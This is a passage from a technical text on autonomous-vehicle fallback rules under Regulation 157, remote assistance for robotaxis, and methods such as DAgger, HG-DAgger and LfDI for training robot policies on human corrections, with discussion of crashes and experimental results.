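The car must normally wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, but the driver may have less than ten seconds' warning of a danger. At 130 km/h, a car that detects a fallen load 150 metres ahead will reach it in about four seconds. The system therefore has to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and must brake hard or swerve if a collision becomes imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre at once.

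All of this depends on the system detecting that it must return control. The regulation requires it to recognise every such situation, which is difficult for a learned policy. Pomerleau's network, which steered by a triangle of grass, had no way to recognise that the guardrail was a problem. A similar system would not issue a demand, so the ten-second period would not start.

The car must stop where the system estimates the risk is lowest, which could be a hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. If the car can change lanes, it normally waits until three seconds after the stopping manoeuvre begins before doing so. Once the car is stationary, the system switches off and leaves the hazard lights on, and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system until they restart the engine.

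### Checking that the driver is available

The car must also check continuously that the driver could respond. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a transition demand. It must warn the driver immediately if it has detected fewer than two signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand.

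If a driver falls asleep just after passing both checks, these limits allow the car to take more than a minute to stop. It could take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, then give a 15-second warning and a ten-second transition demand before braking for nine seconds. From 130 km/h, it would cover about 2.1 kilometres in those 64 seconds. A camera that detects closed eyes can make the delay much shorter, and the regulation allows a car to treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

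Blinking shows that a driver is probably awake but not that they know what the traffic is doing. The regulation partly allows for this. When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a demand, the system switches off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking mainly at the road or mirrors. Automatic emergency braking must stay available afterwards. But the drivers who watched the road and still hit a rubbish bag on Volvo's test track would probably have passed the attentiveness check.

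### Which Level 3 cars people can buy

In February 2026, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS offered Level 3 in Germany, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Neither the updated 7 Series nor the updated S-Class has it, so private buyers in Europe and the United States have few or no new Level 3 cars to choose from.

| Maker | Level 3 system | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
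| BMW | Up to 60 km/h in the 7 Series | Withdrawn from the updated car; development continues |
| Mercedes | Up to 95 km/h in Germany and 40 miles an hour in California and Nevada | Absent from the updated S-Class; return promised without a date |
| Stellantis | Announced as ready in February 2025 | Shelved before reaching the market |
| BYD | Road tests at up to 120 km/h in China | Commercial use possible in 2028 |
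| Volkswagen | Permit for road tests in Hefei, China | Aims to have the technology ready by 2027 |

BMW said too few customers bought its Level 3 system to make it profitable. BMWBLOG reported that the option cost €5,110 in Germany and didn't work in roadworks, in rain or below 3 °C. BMW's newer Level 2 system costs €1,450 on the iX3. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, confirmed in November that the 7 Series still lacked Level 3.

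Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered the system's value to customers and the difficulty of certifying it state by state in the US. heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* adds that drivers saw too little benefit in a restricted system that could ask them to take over within a few seconds. Stellantis says its technology remains available but acknowledges that no product reached the market, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese report on the retreat of three carmakers.

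China is moving towards Level 3, so far mostly through trials. Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026) reported that China granted its first conditional approvals in December 2025 and was preparing a second group of pilot approvals in October 2026. The BYD date comes from a senior vice president quoted in TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). A mandatory Chinese safety standard for Levels 3 and 4 takes effect on 1 July 2027. It also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

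### When the stop itself is dangerous

A car that stops on a motorway can be hit by other traffic, as happened in two fatal crashes in the United States in October 2025. At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. One lorry clipped it and pushed it into another, killing the driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A Ford pickup hit it from behind, and its driver also died. Popa reported in September 2026 that the news site Electrek had matched both crashes to Tesla's filings with the US regulator, which listed driver assistance as verified to be engaged.

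The public evidence doesn't establish that these stops were failed minimal risk manoeuvres. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says the filings suggest that a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, but a driver could have braked to a stop within that time. Because Tesla blacked out its account of what happened, the public can't tell whether the software stopped for an object that wasn't there, responded to an inattentive driver, suffered a fault or played no part.

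Stopping removes the risk of hitting something ahead but makes the car an obstacle for everyone behind. Suppose a lorry approaches at 105 km/h, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. To avoid a stationary car, the driver has to notice it from about 129 metres away. If the car is still moving at 60 km/h, about 34 metres is enough. At night, the driver may also need time to realise that the lights ahead belong to a car that isn't moving.

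Driving slowly to the next hard shoulder is often safer than stopping immediately, provided the car can still detect its surroundings and steer. But changing lanes is harder than braking, and the car may be attempting it because it is already in conditions its training didn't cover. Designers can reduce this problem by giving the fallback its own simpler controller and, ideally, separate sensors. The car could also store a short safe path and update it continuously, so that it has a route to follow if its cameras fail.

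Cutting the power is a reasonable emergency response for many machines on a workbench, but a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power.

### Cruise's attempt to pull over

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to get out of the way by pulling over with the woman underneath, which dragged her about six metres and injured her further.

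Cruise explained in its recall notice to the US road-safety regulator the following month that the car's collision-detection software had wrongly classified the impact as one from the side. After a minor side impact, pulling out of traffic is usually sensible, since it protects the people in the car and lets others pass, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles.

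Whether a car should stop where it is or leave the lane depends on what has just happened. Leaving the lane might have saved the two Tesla drivers, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. The system has to choose when it is more likely than usual to be wrong about what has happened. After a collision, it seems reasonable to make a car stay still until a person or an independent sensor has checked around and beneath it, although this would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic after a trivial bump.

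Regulation 157 bans a car from driving off by itself after a minimal risk manoeuvre, but not after every emergency stop. A car that has stopped to avoid a collision may do so.

### What remote assistants decide

Once a driverless car has stopped, a remote assistant can often get it moving again. At Waymo, the robotaxi company, remote workers answer questions from the car's software, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). An assistant might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way around a parked lorry. The car still steers and brakes itself, and it has to check for pedestrians and other traffic as it follows the advice.

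Remote assistance can tolerate longer delays than remote driving. The car has to send its question and camera pictures, wait for somebody to become free and give that person time to understand the scene. If this takes 20 seconds, a car waiting safely at a junction just arrives late. A car moving at 100 km/h would travel 556 metres in that time, so the assistant can't help it avoid an immediate danger. Remote drivers need a much faster connection, because a car at 50 km/h moves seven metres if there is half a second between the camera image and the wheels' response.

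The car can reject some bad advice, such as a path that leads into a wall, but it can't easily correct a wrong answer to its own question. In a 2026 preliminary report, the US National Transportation Safety Board described a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Safer designs might ask a second person when the answer would allow something dangerous, or make the car wait if its cameras still suggest flashing lights. Both would take more of the assistants' time.

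### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and Waymo's cars stopped in the streets. In Waymo's account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the resulting delays added to congestion. Waymo then paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

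Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. This is good evidence that they could handle the situation in principle, but Waymo doesn't say in its account how many cars stalled, how long they waited or how many assistants were working, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate or judge whether the staffing was reasonable. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation largely fits this, since the company had designed the confirmation checks for early deployment and was still adapting them to a larger fleet.

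Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Extra assistants can't help a car that has lost its connection to them. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

Some stalled cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars in the right order. An assistant who handles one car's question at a time may not see that another car has to move first.

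Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks, so its safety depends on how often assistants had been correcting the cars' judgement at dark junctions. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that the incident showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote help.

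### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, and each needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, the number of helpers busy at any moment is

1,000 × 1 / 120 ≈ 8.3

Even on an ordinary day, the company would need more than nine helpers on duty to give good service, because requests sometimes arrive together. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a car would wait about 68 seconds on average with nine helpers and about three seconds with twelve.

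If the cars start asking for help ten times as often, about 83 requests will arrive per minute at first, and the twelve helpers on duty can answer only 12. The company would need about 83 helpers to keep up. With twelve, half of the 1,000 cars will be stuck within the first 11 minutes. The queue eventually stops growing because waiting cars make no new requests, but by then about 856 cars will be waiting or receiving help, and a car that has just stopped will wait about 71 minutes.

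If the cars needed help independently of one another, requests would average 8.3 a minute, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, and a minute with 83 would practically never happen. But cars in a fleet run the same policy, trained on the same data, so they tend to have the same gaps in their coverage. A power cut, flood or unusual road marking can put hundreds of them in one of those gaps within minutes. A faulty software update could affect them all without any change on the roads. A city's human drivers have more varied experience, and most can work out what to do at a dark traffic light without help.

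A company that staffs for an average month will therefore be unprepared when help matters most. Keeping 83 people ready for a rare surge would be expensive, and those people might struggle to stay attentive. It may be cheaper to apply one answer to every car at the same junction, or to give priority to cars that are blocking an ambulance. The company can also take cars off the road before the queue grows too long, but only if the cars can find somewhere to park without help.

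### Whether a person should be the fallback at all

The case for keeping a person in the car is that a driver can handle events no designer foresaw and keep going where the car could only stop. A driver also doesn't depend on a mobile network. If 1,000 private cars meet the same problem at once, each has its own driver, so no car has to wait for help. A competent driver would probably help somebody stuck in the centre lane of a motorway at night more than a perfectly executed stop would.

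Others would allow only systems that can reach safety alone. A manufacturer can test a car's automatic stop thousands of times, but it can't guarantee that every driver will be awake and ready. A driver who takes over promptly may still choose the wrong manoeuvre. Regulation 157 already requires a Level 3 car to be able to stop without its driver, so the manufacturer has to develop much of the independent fallback. On this view, it should complete that fallback rather than rely on a driver who has been told they can watch a film.

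A simple comparison helps to identify the disagreement. Let h be the chance that a driver who responds then has a serious crash, s the chance that the car's own stop leads to one, and q the share of requests that nobody answers. If the car asks the driver first and stops only if there is no response, the risk per request is

(1 − q)h + qs

Asking the driver to take over is safer than stopping without asking whenever the risk after a driver takes over is lower than the risk of the car stopping itself. This is true however often drivers fail to respond. If the car can stop dependably on its own, sleeping drivers are therefore not a decisive objection to human fallback, and how well people drive after responding matters more.

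Whether a car should stop immediately or ask the driver to take over first can depend on the stretch of road. Suppose that one takeover in 5,000 leads to a serious crash, and that 5 per cent of requests go unanswered, in which case the car stops. If one stop in 1,000 in a live lane leads to a serious crash, asking first reduces the risk to about one in 4,200. If a wide hard shoulder makes the risk of stopping only one in 20,000, asking first raises it to about one in 5,200. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a car shouldn't use the same fallback everywhere.

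The comparison also assumes that waiting for the driver adds no risk. This is reasonable if the car needs help with an exit two kilometres away, but not if its steering is already unreliable. The comparison also leaves out what happens after the stop. Waymo's stalled cars had stopped without a driver, but they obstructed the streets and needed people to get them moving. A system that can reach safety alone should also be able to avoid blocking an emergency route when nobody responds to its request for help.

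The best arrangement seems to be a car that can always reach a reasonably safe place by itself but also lets a capable person keep driving where stopping would be worse. Level 3 under Regulation 157 comes close to this in principle, but BMW and Mercedes have found too few customers for it. Their Level 2 replacements depend more on the driver, who may have to notice a problem without any warning from the car. These cars may still be able to stop if the driver is unresponsive, but that won't help if neither the car nor the driver has detected the hazard.

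## Training the system on the corrections people make

A takeover or a safe stop deals with only one failure. If the policy stays the same, it will probably fail in the same way the next time that situation arises, and so will every other car or robot that runs it. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding people's corrections to the training data, but corrections are hard to learn from because the person has often acted late and may still be getting used to the controls, and the recording doesn't show which action caused the trouble.

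### DAgger step by step

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method by Ross and colleagues from which most later work descends. It needs an expert who can name the right action in any state. The algorithm is short:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy.
2. In round i, choose a share βᵢ of the decisions for the expert to make. The current policy makes the rest.
3. Run this mixture several times, for T steps each.
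4. For every state it reached, record the action the expert would take there.
5. Add these pairs to D, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever policy did best in a validation test.

The expert usually makes every decision in the first round, so that round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest version, the policy makes every decision from then on, and the expert only supplies labels. If a lane-keeping car drifts towards the verge the first time it drives itself, the new data contain views from the verge, each paired with the steering the expert would have chosen. The next policy may cope with the verge but run wide in a tight bend, and the following round then adds views from the outside of the bend.

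Keeping the old data matters because a policy trained only on the latest round could lose the ability to drive in the middle of the lane. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough data in each round, at least one of the policies will make few errors in the states its own actions lead to. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of a run. The proof also requires that some single policy can fit all the accumulated data well, so DAgger can't make up for a network that is too simple for the task.

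### The kart and the plumber

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each game image. The policy was a very simple one that shrank the image to 25 by 19 pixels and calculated the steering as a weighted sum of the colour values, five times a second.

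Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. With behaviour cloning, extra expert laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. At five decisions a second, 15 rounds is about 50 minutes of driving. SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

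The other game was Super Mario Bros., in which the policy chose which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each press. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned player sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been, and stayed stuck. More demonstrations didn't help, because the expert kept jumping early. DAgger's player also got stuck in the early rounds, but each time the expert labelled the situation with the buttons that would free it, and later policies learned to press them.

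On stages about 4,250 units long, the simplest version of DAgger averaged 2,980 units. Letting the expert make half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised the average slightly, to 3,030. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest version filled the early datasets with near-identical images of Mario stuck in one place. Occasional button presses by the expert freed him, so he reached more varied situations.

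Both experiments had conditions that real robots lack. The game put a fallen kart back on the track, so falling off did no harm, and the planning program could label thousands of states without the fatigue or confusion a person might experience.

### Why people label badly without control

In DAgger's simplest form, a partly trained policy drives the car while a person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on it. This is dangerous in a real car, and it also corrupts the labels. Suppose the car drifts right and the person steers five degrees left. The car doesn't respond, so they try ten degrees and then twenty. The dataset now records twenty degrees as the correct response to a small drift.

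Giving the expert some of the decisions doesn't fully solve this. If control passes back and forth at random several times a second, the wheel responds to the expert only some of the time, which feels like a delay. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare the danger to a known problem in aviation, where pilots who overcorrect can make the aircraft oscillate. Giving the expert a larger share of the decisions improves their control, but it also makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations.

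Labelling is even harder for robot arms. A person watching a recording of a car can turn a wheel to show what they would have done, but Wu and colleagues point out that there is no obvious way to show this for a robot with two arms and many joints.

### HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger, the human-gated version of DAgger, lets a person take over when they judge that the system has entered an unsafe state. The person then has sole control until they hand it back. Only the segments under human control enter the training data, so every recorded action had its normal effect on the car.

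Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the vehicle had to weave between parked cars about 30 metres apart. Each method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 of a driver's actions, then trained for five rounds with up to 2,000 new actions in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in the later rounds. By the fifth round under DAgger, the expert was making only about 44 per cent of the decisions, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls had begun to affect the labels.

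Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the test drives, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The road-departure and collision rates imply that the cloned and DAgger policies drove only about a kilometre each, so the difference between one collision and none means very little. Kelly and colleagues treat these results as a reason for further testing.

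HG-DAgger also learns a threshold for doubt about its policy. It measures doubt by the disagreement between several copies of the network, and logs it each time a person takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of the logged values, so after 40 takeovers it would be the average doubt at the last ten. Kelly and colleagues use the latest takeovers because they involve policies most like the final one.

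To test the threshold, they started simulated drives from comparable positions on either side of it. Drives that began above it had about 12 times as many collisions per metre and 20 times as many road departures as those that began below. This is good evidence that the doubt measure is informative about risk. But the threshold is the average doubt at the last ten takeovers, which is rather lenient for an alarm. If doubt at those takeovers was spread evenly around the average, the alarm would not have sounded at about five of them.

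Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger, a condition that rules out much motorway driving.

Robot arms suit this method better because they often move slowly enough for someone to step in. Wu and colleagues used HG-DAgger with their motorised controls. On an industrial picking task, a policy trained on 36 ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 66.7 per cent of trials, compared with 77.7 per cent for one trained on 12 demonstrations and 24 corrected runs. For transporting parts, with 20 runs in total, the figures were 58.3 and 91.7 per cent. The corrected runs also took less human effort, since the operator controlled only part of each.

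The advantage of corrections over ordinary demonstrations depends on the task. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, where a trained program served as the expert, 40 runs of either kind gave 93 per cent success at moving a can. On a longer two-armed task with 20 runs, corrections gave 97 per cent success, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary demonstrations. Training a new policy from scratch on all the data at the end usually worked better than updating the same network after each round.

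### The moments before a takeover

When a person takes over, the recording also contains the actions the policy took just before. A policy that makes ten decisions a second and drifts for two seconds produces 20 pairs of a situation and an action, and at least some of those actions were wrong. HG-DAgger discards all such pairs, which avoids teaching the policy to repeat its mistakes but also loses the best evidence of where they began.

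In *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment*, Bi, Xiao and colleagues (2018) trained a small wheeled robot to move among pedestrians on a university campus. They kept the steps recorded before the operator took over, but rewrote the actions. The program measured the difference between the robot's action and the operator's, and spread that correction back over the stored steps. Bi and colleagues corrected the earlier steps because people need time to react and a mistake usually builds up over several steps. The rewritten actions are guesses, however, much like the steering angles Pomerleau calculated for his shifted images.

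In 2020, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed penalising the moments before a takeover. According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), their method labels states shortly before an intervention as bad and states without one as good, learns a cost function from these labels, and then trains the policy both to copy the expert and to avoid high costs. The policy can therefore learn from stretches where no person acted. But the labels are reliable only if the person intervened promptly. If they waited five seconds and the penalty covers only the last second, the method counts four seconds of drift as good driving.

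A gentler option is to keep everything but give it different weights. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, do this in a system called Sirius, which chooses the policy that maximises the average of

w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in state s, and w is the weight of that example. Sirius sorts the data into demonstrations, the robot's own actions, human interventions and the moments just before an intervention. It gives interventions a high weight because they come from difficult situations, and the moments before them a low weight. It keeps the robot's other actions on the assumption that they were reasonable if nobody intervened.

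Sirius beat the best competing methods' success rates by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues also found that it could discard 85 per cent of its stored data with no loss of performance, since most routine runs are so alike that they add little.

All of these methods assume that a takeover signals a mistake by the system. But a driver may take over because they want a different exit, so anyone training on customers' driving would need to filter out planned manoeuvres, as Wang and Zhou did.

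### What late corrections teach

If a person takes over only when the car reaches the verge, the policy learns how to return from the verge but may not learn to stop drifting towards it. The car passes the point half a metre off centre on its way back, but it is already pointing inwards by then, so the recording doesn't show how to stop an outward drift at that point. The retrained car may keep drifting to the verge and coming back.

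Late corrections might have a compensating benefit, since they cover more unusual situations. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a simulated humanoid robot. The robot was too hard for people to control, so a trained program acted as the expert. The program took over once the robot's recent errors added up to more than a set tolerance, so a higher tolerance meant a later takeover. The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on datasets of equal size.

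| Delay before the expert took over | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 194 |
| Average | 3,714 | 310 |
| High | 3,343 | 323 |

Late corrections reduced the reward by about a fifth. The expert's recorded actions were equally skilled in all three cases, so clumsy recoveries can't explain the drop. The drop might be larger with real supervisors.

### Learning from the delay itself

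Zhu and colleagues designed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) to identify which earlier actions led to the takeover. It compares stretches of driving from different runs, because simply lengthening the penalty window would also penalize safe actions.

Suppose a supervisor takes over once the total error exceeds their tolerance, α. If they took over at the end of stretch A, the errors in A added up to more than α. If a supervisor with the same or a lower tolerance let stretch B pass, the errors in B stayed below that tolerance, so A must have been worse than B. If B's supervisor was more tolerant, we can't tell which stretch was worse, because B may have contained serious errors that this supervisor let pass. LfDI leaves such pairs out.

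It then trains a cost function to agree with these comparisons. If C(A) is the sum of the learned costs over stretch A, the model gives the probability that A was worse than B as

e^C(A) / (e^C(A) + e^C(B))

With costs of 3 and 1, for example, the probability is 88 per cent. An action gets a high cost if it keeps appearing more often in the worse stretches than in the better ones. The comparisons alone don't determine the costs precisely enough, so LfDI also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the function to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of the change. Finally, it trains the policy to copy the expert where expert actions exist and to choose low-cost actions everywhere.

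The method has to know how tolerant the supervisor was, so it asks them. People rate each takeover on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Situation when the person took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | A significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A critical state that needs immediate action |
| 4 | Too late to prevent the run from ending |

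LfDI also uses runs that nobody supervised and automatically gives a rating of 4 to those that end in failure. Zhu and colleagues compared LfDI with HG-DAgger on three simulated roads, with people as the experts. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Simulated road | Runs that ended early, HG-DAgger (%) | Runs that ended early, LfDI (%) | Progress, HG-DAgger | Progress, LfDI |
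|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 | 34 | 510 units | 928 units |
| Roundabout | 36 | 24 | 61% completed | 72% completed |
| Intersection | 45 | 40 | 52% completed | 51% completed |

Part of the improvement on the highway comes from the extra data in the unsupervised runs rather than from interpreting delays. Without that data, 50 per cent of LfDI's runs ended early. The highway also had the most interventions to learn from, at over 2,200. The earlier penalty method by Spencer and colleagues failed in every highway run. Zhu and colleagues think late takeovers had made its estimates of dangerous states too optimistic.

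LfDI depends heavily on honest and accurate ratings. When Zhu and colleagues replaced people's ratings with the tolerance they had been asked to apply, the share of highway runs that ended early rose from 34 to 58 per cent. A researcher may rate each takeover carefully, but a car owner might not bother, or might not want to admit having been on the phone. A driver-facing camera might be able to estimate the delay instead. All the evidence so far comes from simulation, and a policy that still fails on a third of its runs is far from ready for the road.

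### Combining corrections with reinforcement learning

Copying corrections limits a robot to roughly what its operator can do. Reinforcement learning lets a robot improve further by trying actions and favoring those that lead to success. Random trial and error is slow on real hardware and can break things, so several recent systems use human corrections to guide the robot's attempts.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called HIL-SERL. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. The robot receives a reward only when it succeeds. A person can take over at any time with a SpaceMouse, a small device for moving the robot's arm in three dimensions.

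HIL-SERL learns a Q function from this experience, as ThriftyDAgger does to estimate risk. Success raises the value of the last action, then of the one before it, and so on back through the run. The policy learns to prefer actions with high values. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from runs on the robot, which keeps the many early failures from crowding out the good examples.

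The system learned to assemble a timing belt, install parts on a computer motherboard and whip a block out of a Jenga tower, among other tasks. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. On average, the success rate was about twice that of imitation learning from the same amount of human data, and the robot worked 1.8 times as fast. The comparison matches the amount of human data but not the amount of robot practice, since reinforcement learning can also use the robot's own attempts. That may be the right comparison for a factory, because people's time often costs more than the robot's.

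Large vision-language-action policies are expensive to retrain in this way. Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, leave the large policy unchanged and train a small network to correct it:

action = large policy's action + λ × correction

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, limits how far the correction can go. When a person intervenes, their input replaces the small network's, so they adjust the robot's movement rather than redo it. The person also judges success, because the cameras can't always show whether a plug is fully in its socket. After 1.5 hours of training on real robots, the average success rate exceeded 95 per cent.

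The robotics company Physical Intelligence takes a different approach in RECAP, the method behind its π\*0.6 policy. As *ROVE* describes it, a separate network estimates whether each short sequence of actions made the task more or less likely to succeed. The policy trains on both good and bad sequences, labeled as such, and at run time it is set to produce good ones. RECAP labels all human corrective actions as good, which is reasonable for a simple gripper because people can usually steer one well from the start.

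### When the correction itself is poor

Adding people's corrections to the training data can make a policy worse. In *ROVE*, the people operating a humanoid robot often took over hesitantly, and plain HG-DAgger copied their hesitation along with the useful recoveries. The resulting policy often moved the robot hesitantly, and on both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster, it did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

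Human drivers may cause a similar problem. Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering takes a while to settle after a takeover, so a car trained on everything they do in that time would also learn some of their overcorrections.

*ROVE* divides each run into the policy's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery itself. It subtracts 1 point for each step, which rewards faster completion, and 500 for a failure. A successful rescue would normally hide the policy's failure, so the system also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation. Suppose the operator hesitates for 20 steps after taking over and then needs 100 to finish. The state at the start of the recovery is worth about −100, and the state at takeover about −620. If the penalty came at takeover instead, the hesitation would start from about −120 and look almost as good as the recovery.

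A value network learns these scores from robot runs and from videos of people doing the same tasks. It gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from each state, so that one clumsy rescue doesn't give a recoverable state a low score. *ROVE* then labels the best 30 per cent of action sequences as good, whoever performed them, and trains the policy with those labels.

Over three rounds, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent with the toaster. The evidence for exactly where to place the penalty is weaker. With other settings equal, moving it to the moment of takeover reduced success from 65 to 50 per cent, a difference of three runs in 20.

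### Separate policies for the task and the recovery

A single policy trained on corrections has to learn both how to do the task and how to undo mistakes, and undoing a mistake may mean moving away from the goal. For example, a robot that has jammed a ring on the tip of a peg must push the ring down or take it off before it can stack the next one. *Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy for the task and another for recoveries.

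An AI agent first practises the task in a simulated copy of the workstation, where failures break nothing, and develops recoveries for the mistakes it encounters. On the real robot, a vision-language model watches the cameras. If something goes wrong, it picks a known recovery and checks that the scene is workable again before restarting the task. It calls a person if no recovery applies or the one it tries fails. Demonstrations of the task are used to train the task policy, and demonstrations of recoveries to train the recovery policy. The system keeps the failed segments for analysis but doesn't train on them.

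On four real tasks, with 20 trials each, the average success rate rose from 23.8 to 77.5 per cent after training on the new data. Using the recovery policy as well raised it to 87.5 per cent. The first increase is hard to attribute to the corrections alone. The starting policy had learned from the simulated workstation, so any real data would probably have helped, and there was no comparison with training on an equal number of ordinary real demonstrations.

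Plain imitation worked much better here than it did for the humanoid. The robots had simple grippers, which are easier to control than humanoid hands. People also usually stepped in after the system had stopped and signaled for help, so they rarely had to take over mid-movement.

The systems report human effort in different ways, which makes them hard to compare.

| System | Task | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Reported effort |
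|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Assembly and fast movements | – | Near 100 | 1 to 2.5 hours of robot training |
| HiL-ResRL | Handling and inserting plugs | – | Over 95 | 1.5 hours of robot training |
| *ROVE* | Erasing a whiteboard | 45.0 | 80.0 | 232 new runs, with a person in control for 25.5% of the time |
| *ROVE* | Loading a toaster | 56.7 | 86.7 | 270 new runs, with a person in control for 4.5% of the time |
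| Recova | Four tabletop tasks | 23.8 | 87.5 | In one session, a person in control for 11% of the time |

The time an operator spends in control can greatly understate the work. In the toaster task, the robot often tried to insert the bread three to five times before the operator stepped in, and someone had to watch all of those attempts. Recova comes closer to saving people's time because a model watches instead. Its 14-minute session used four workstations at once, so 11 per cent amounts to about six minutes of human control in 56 minutes of robot time.

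### Fewer and later corrections

As a policy improves, people correct it less often, so it has fewer corrections to learn from. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer human actions in HG-DAgger's last round because the car seldom needed help. On one of Recova's tasks, people took over in seven of eight runs in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. The drop is encouraging, but a policy that needed help in a third of its runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing seven runs without help.

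Finding new mistakes takes much more time as the policy improves. Suppose each run lasts one minute and a person has to watch all of them. If the policy fails in one run in ten, collecting 100 corrections takes about 17 hours. If it fails in one run in 1,000, collecting them takes almost 1,700 hours. Corrections also make up a tiny share of the data. In 1,000 runs of 300 steps, ten takeovers of 30 steps each supply only one training example in 1,000. Engineers can give the corrections more weight in training, but if those ten takeovers supply half of the training signal, the policy may learn one operator's habits.

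The corrections also tend to come later. Zhu and colleagues note that supervisors who trust a policy wait to see whether it will recover from small errors, and some of their own experts did this. Attention also fades during long stretches without incident. As a result, supervisors are slowest to correct the policy's remaining mistakes, which are the hardest to find. This delay may also affect HG-DAgger's doubt threshold, which uses the last quarter of the takeovers because they involve the best policies. Those may be the takeovers in which supervisors waited longest to step in. If doubt grows as the car drifts further, late takeovers raise the threshold and delay any alarm based on it.

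A falling intervention rate can mean that either the policy or the supervisor has changed. Engineers can tell these explanations apart by also measuring how often the policy succeeds without help. The size of the fall also depends on where each system started. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA had more room to improve because it began with more interventions, partly because it rewinds the robot after a failure.

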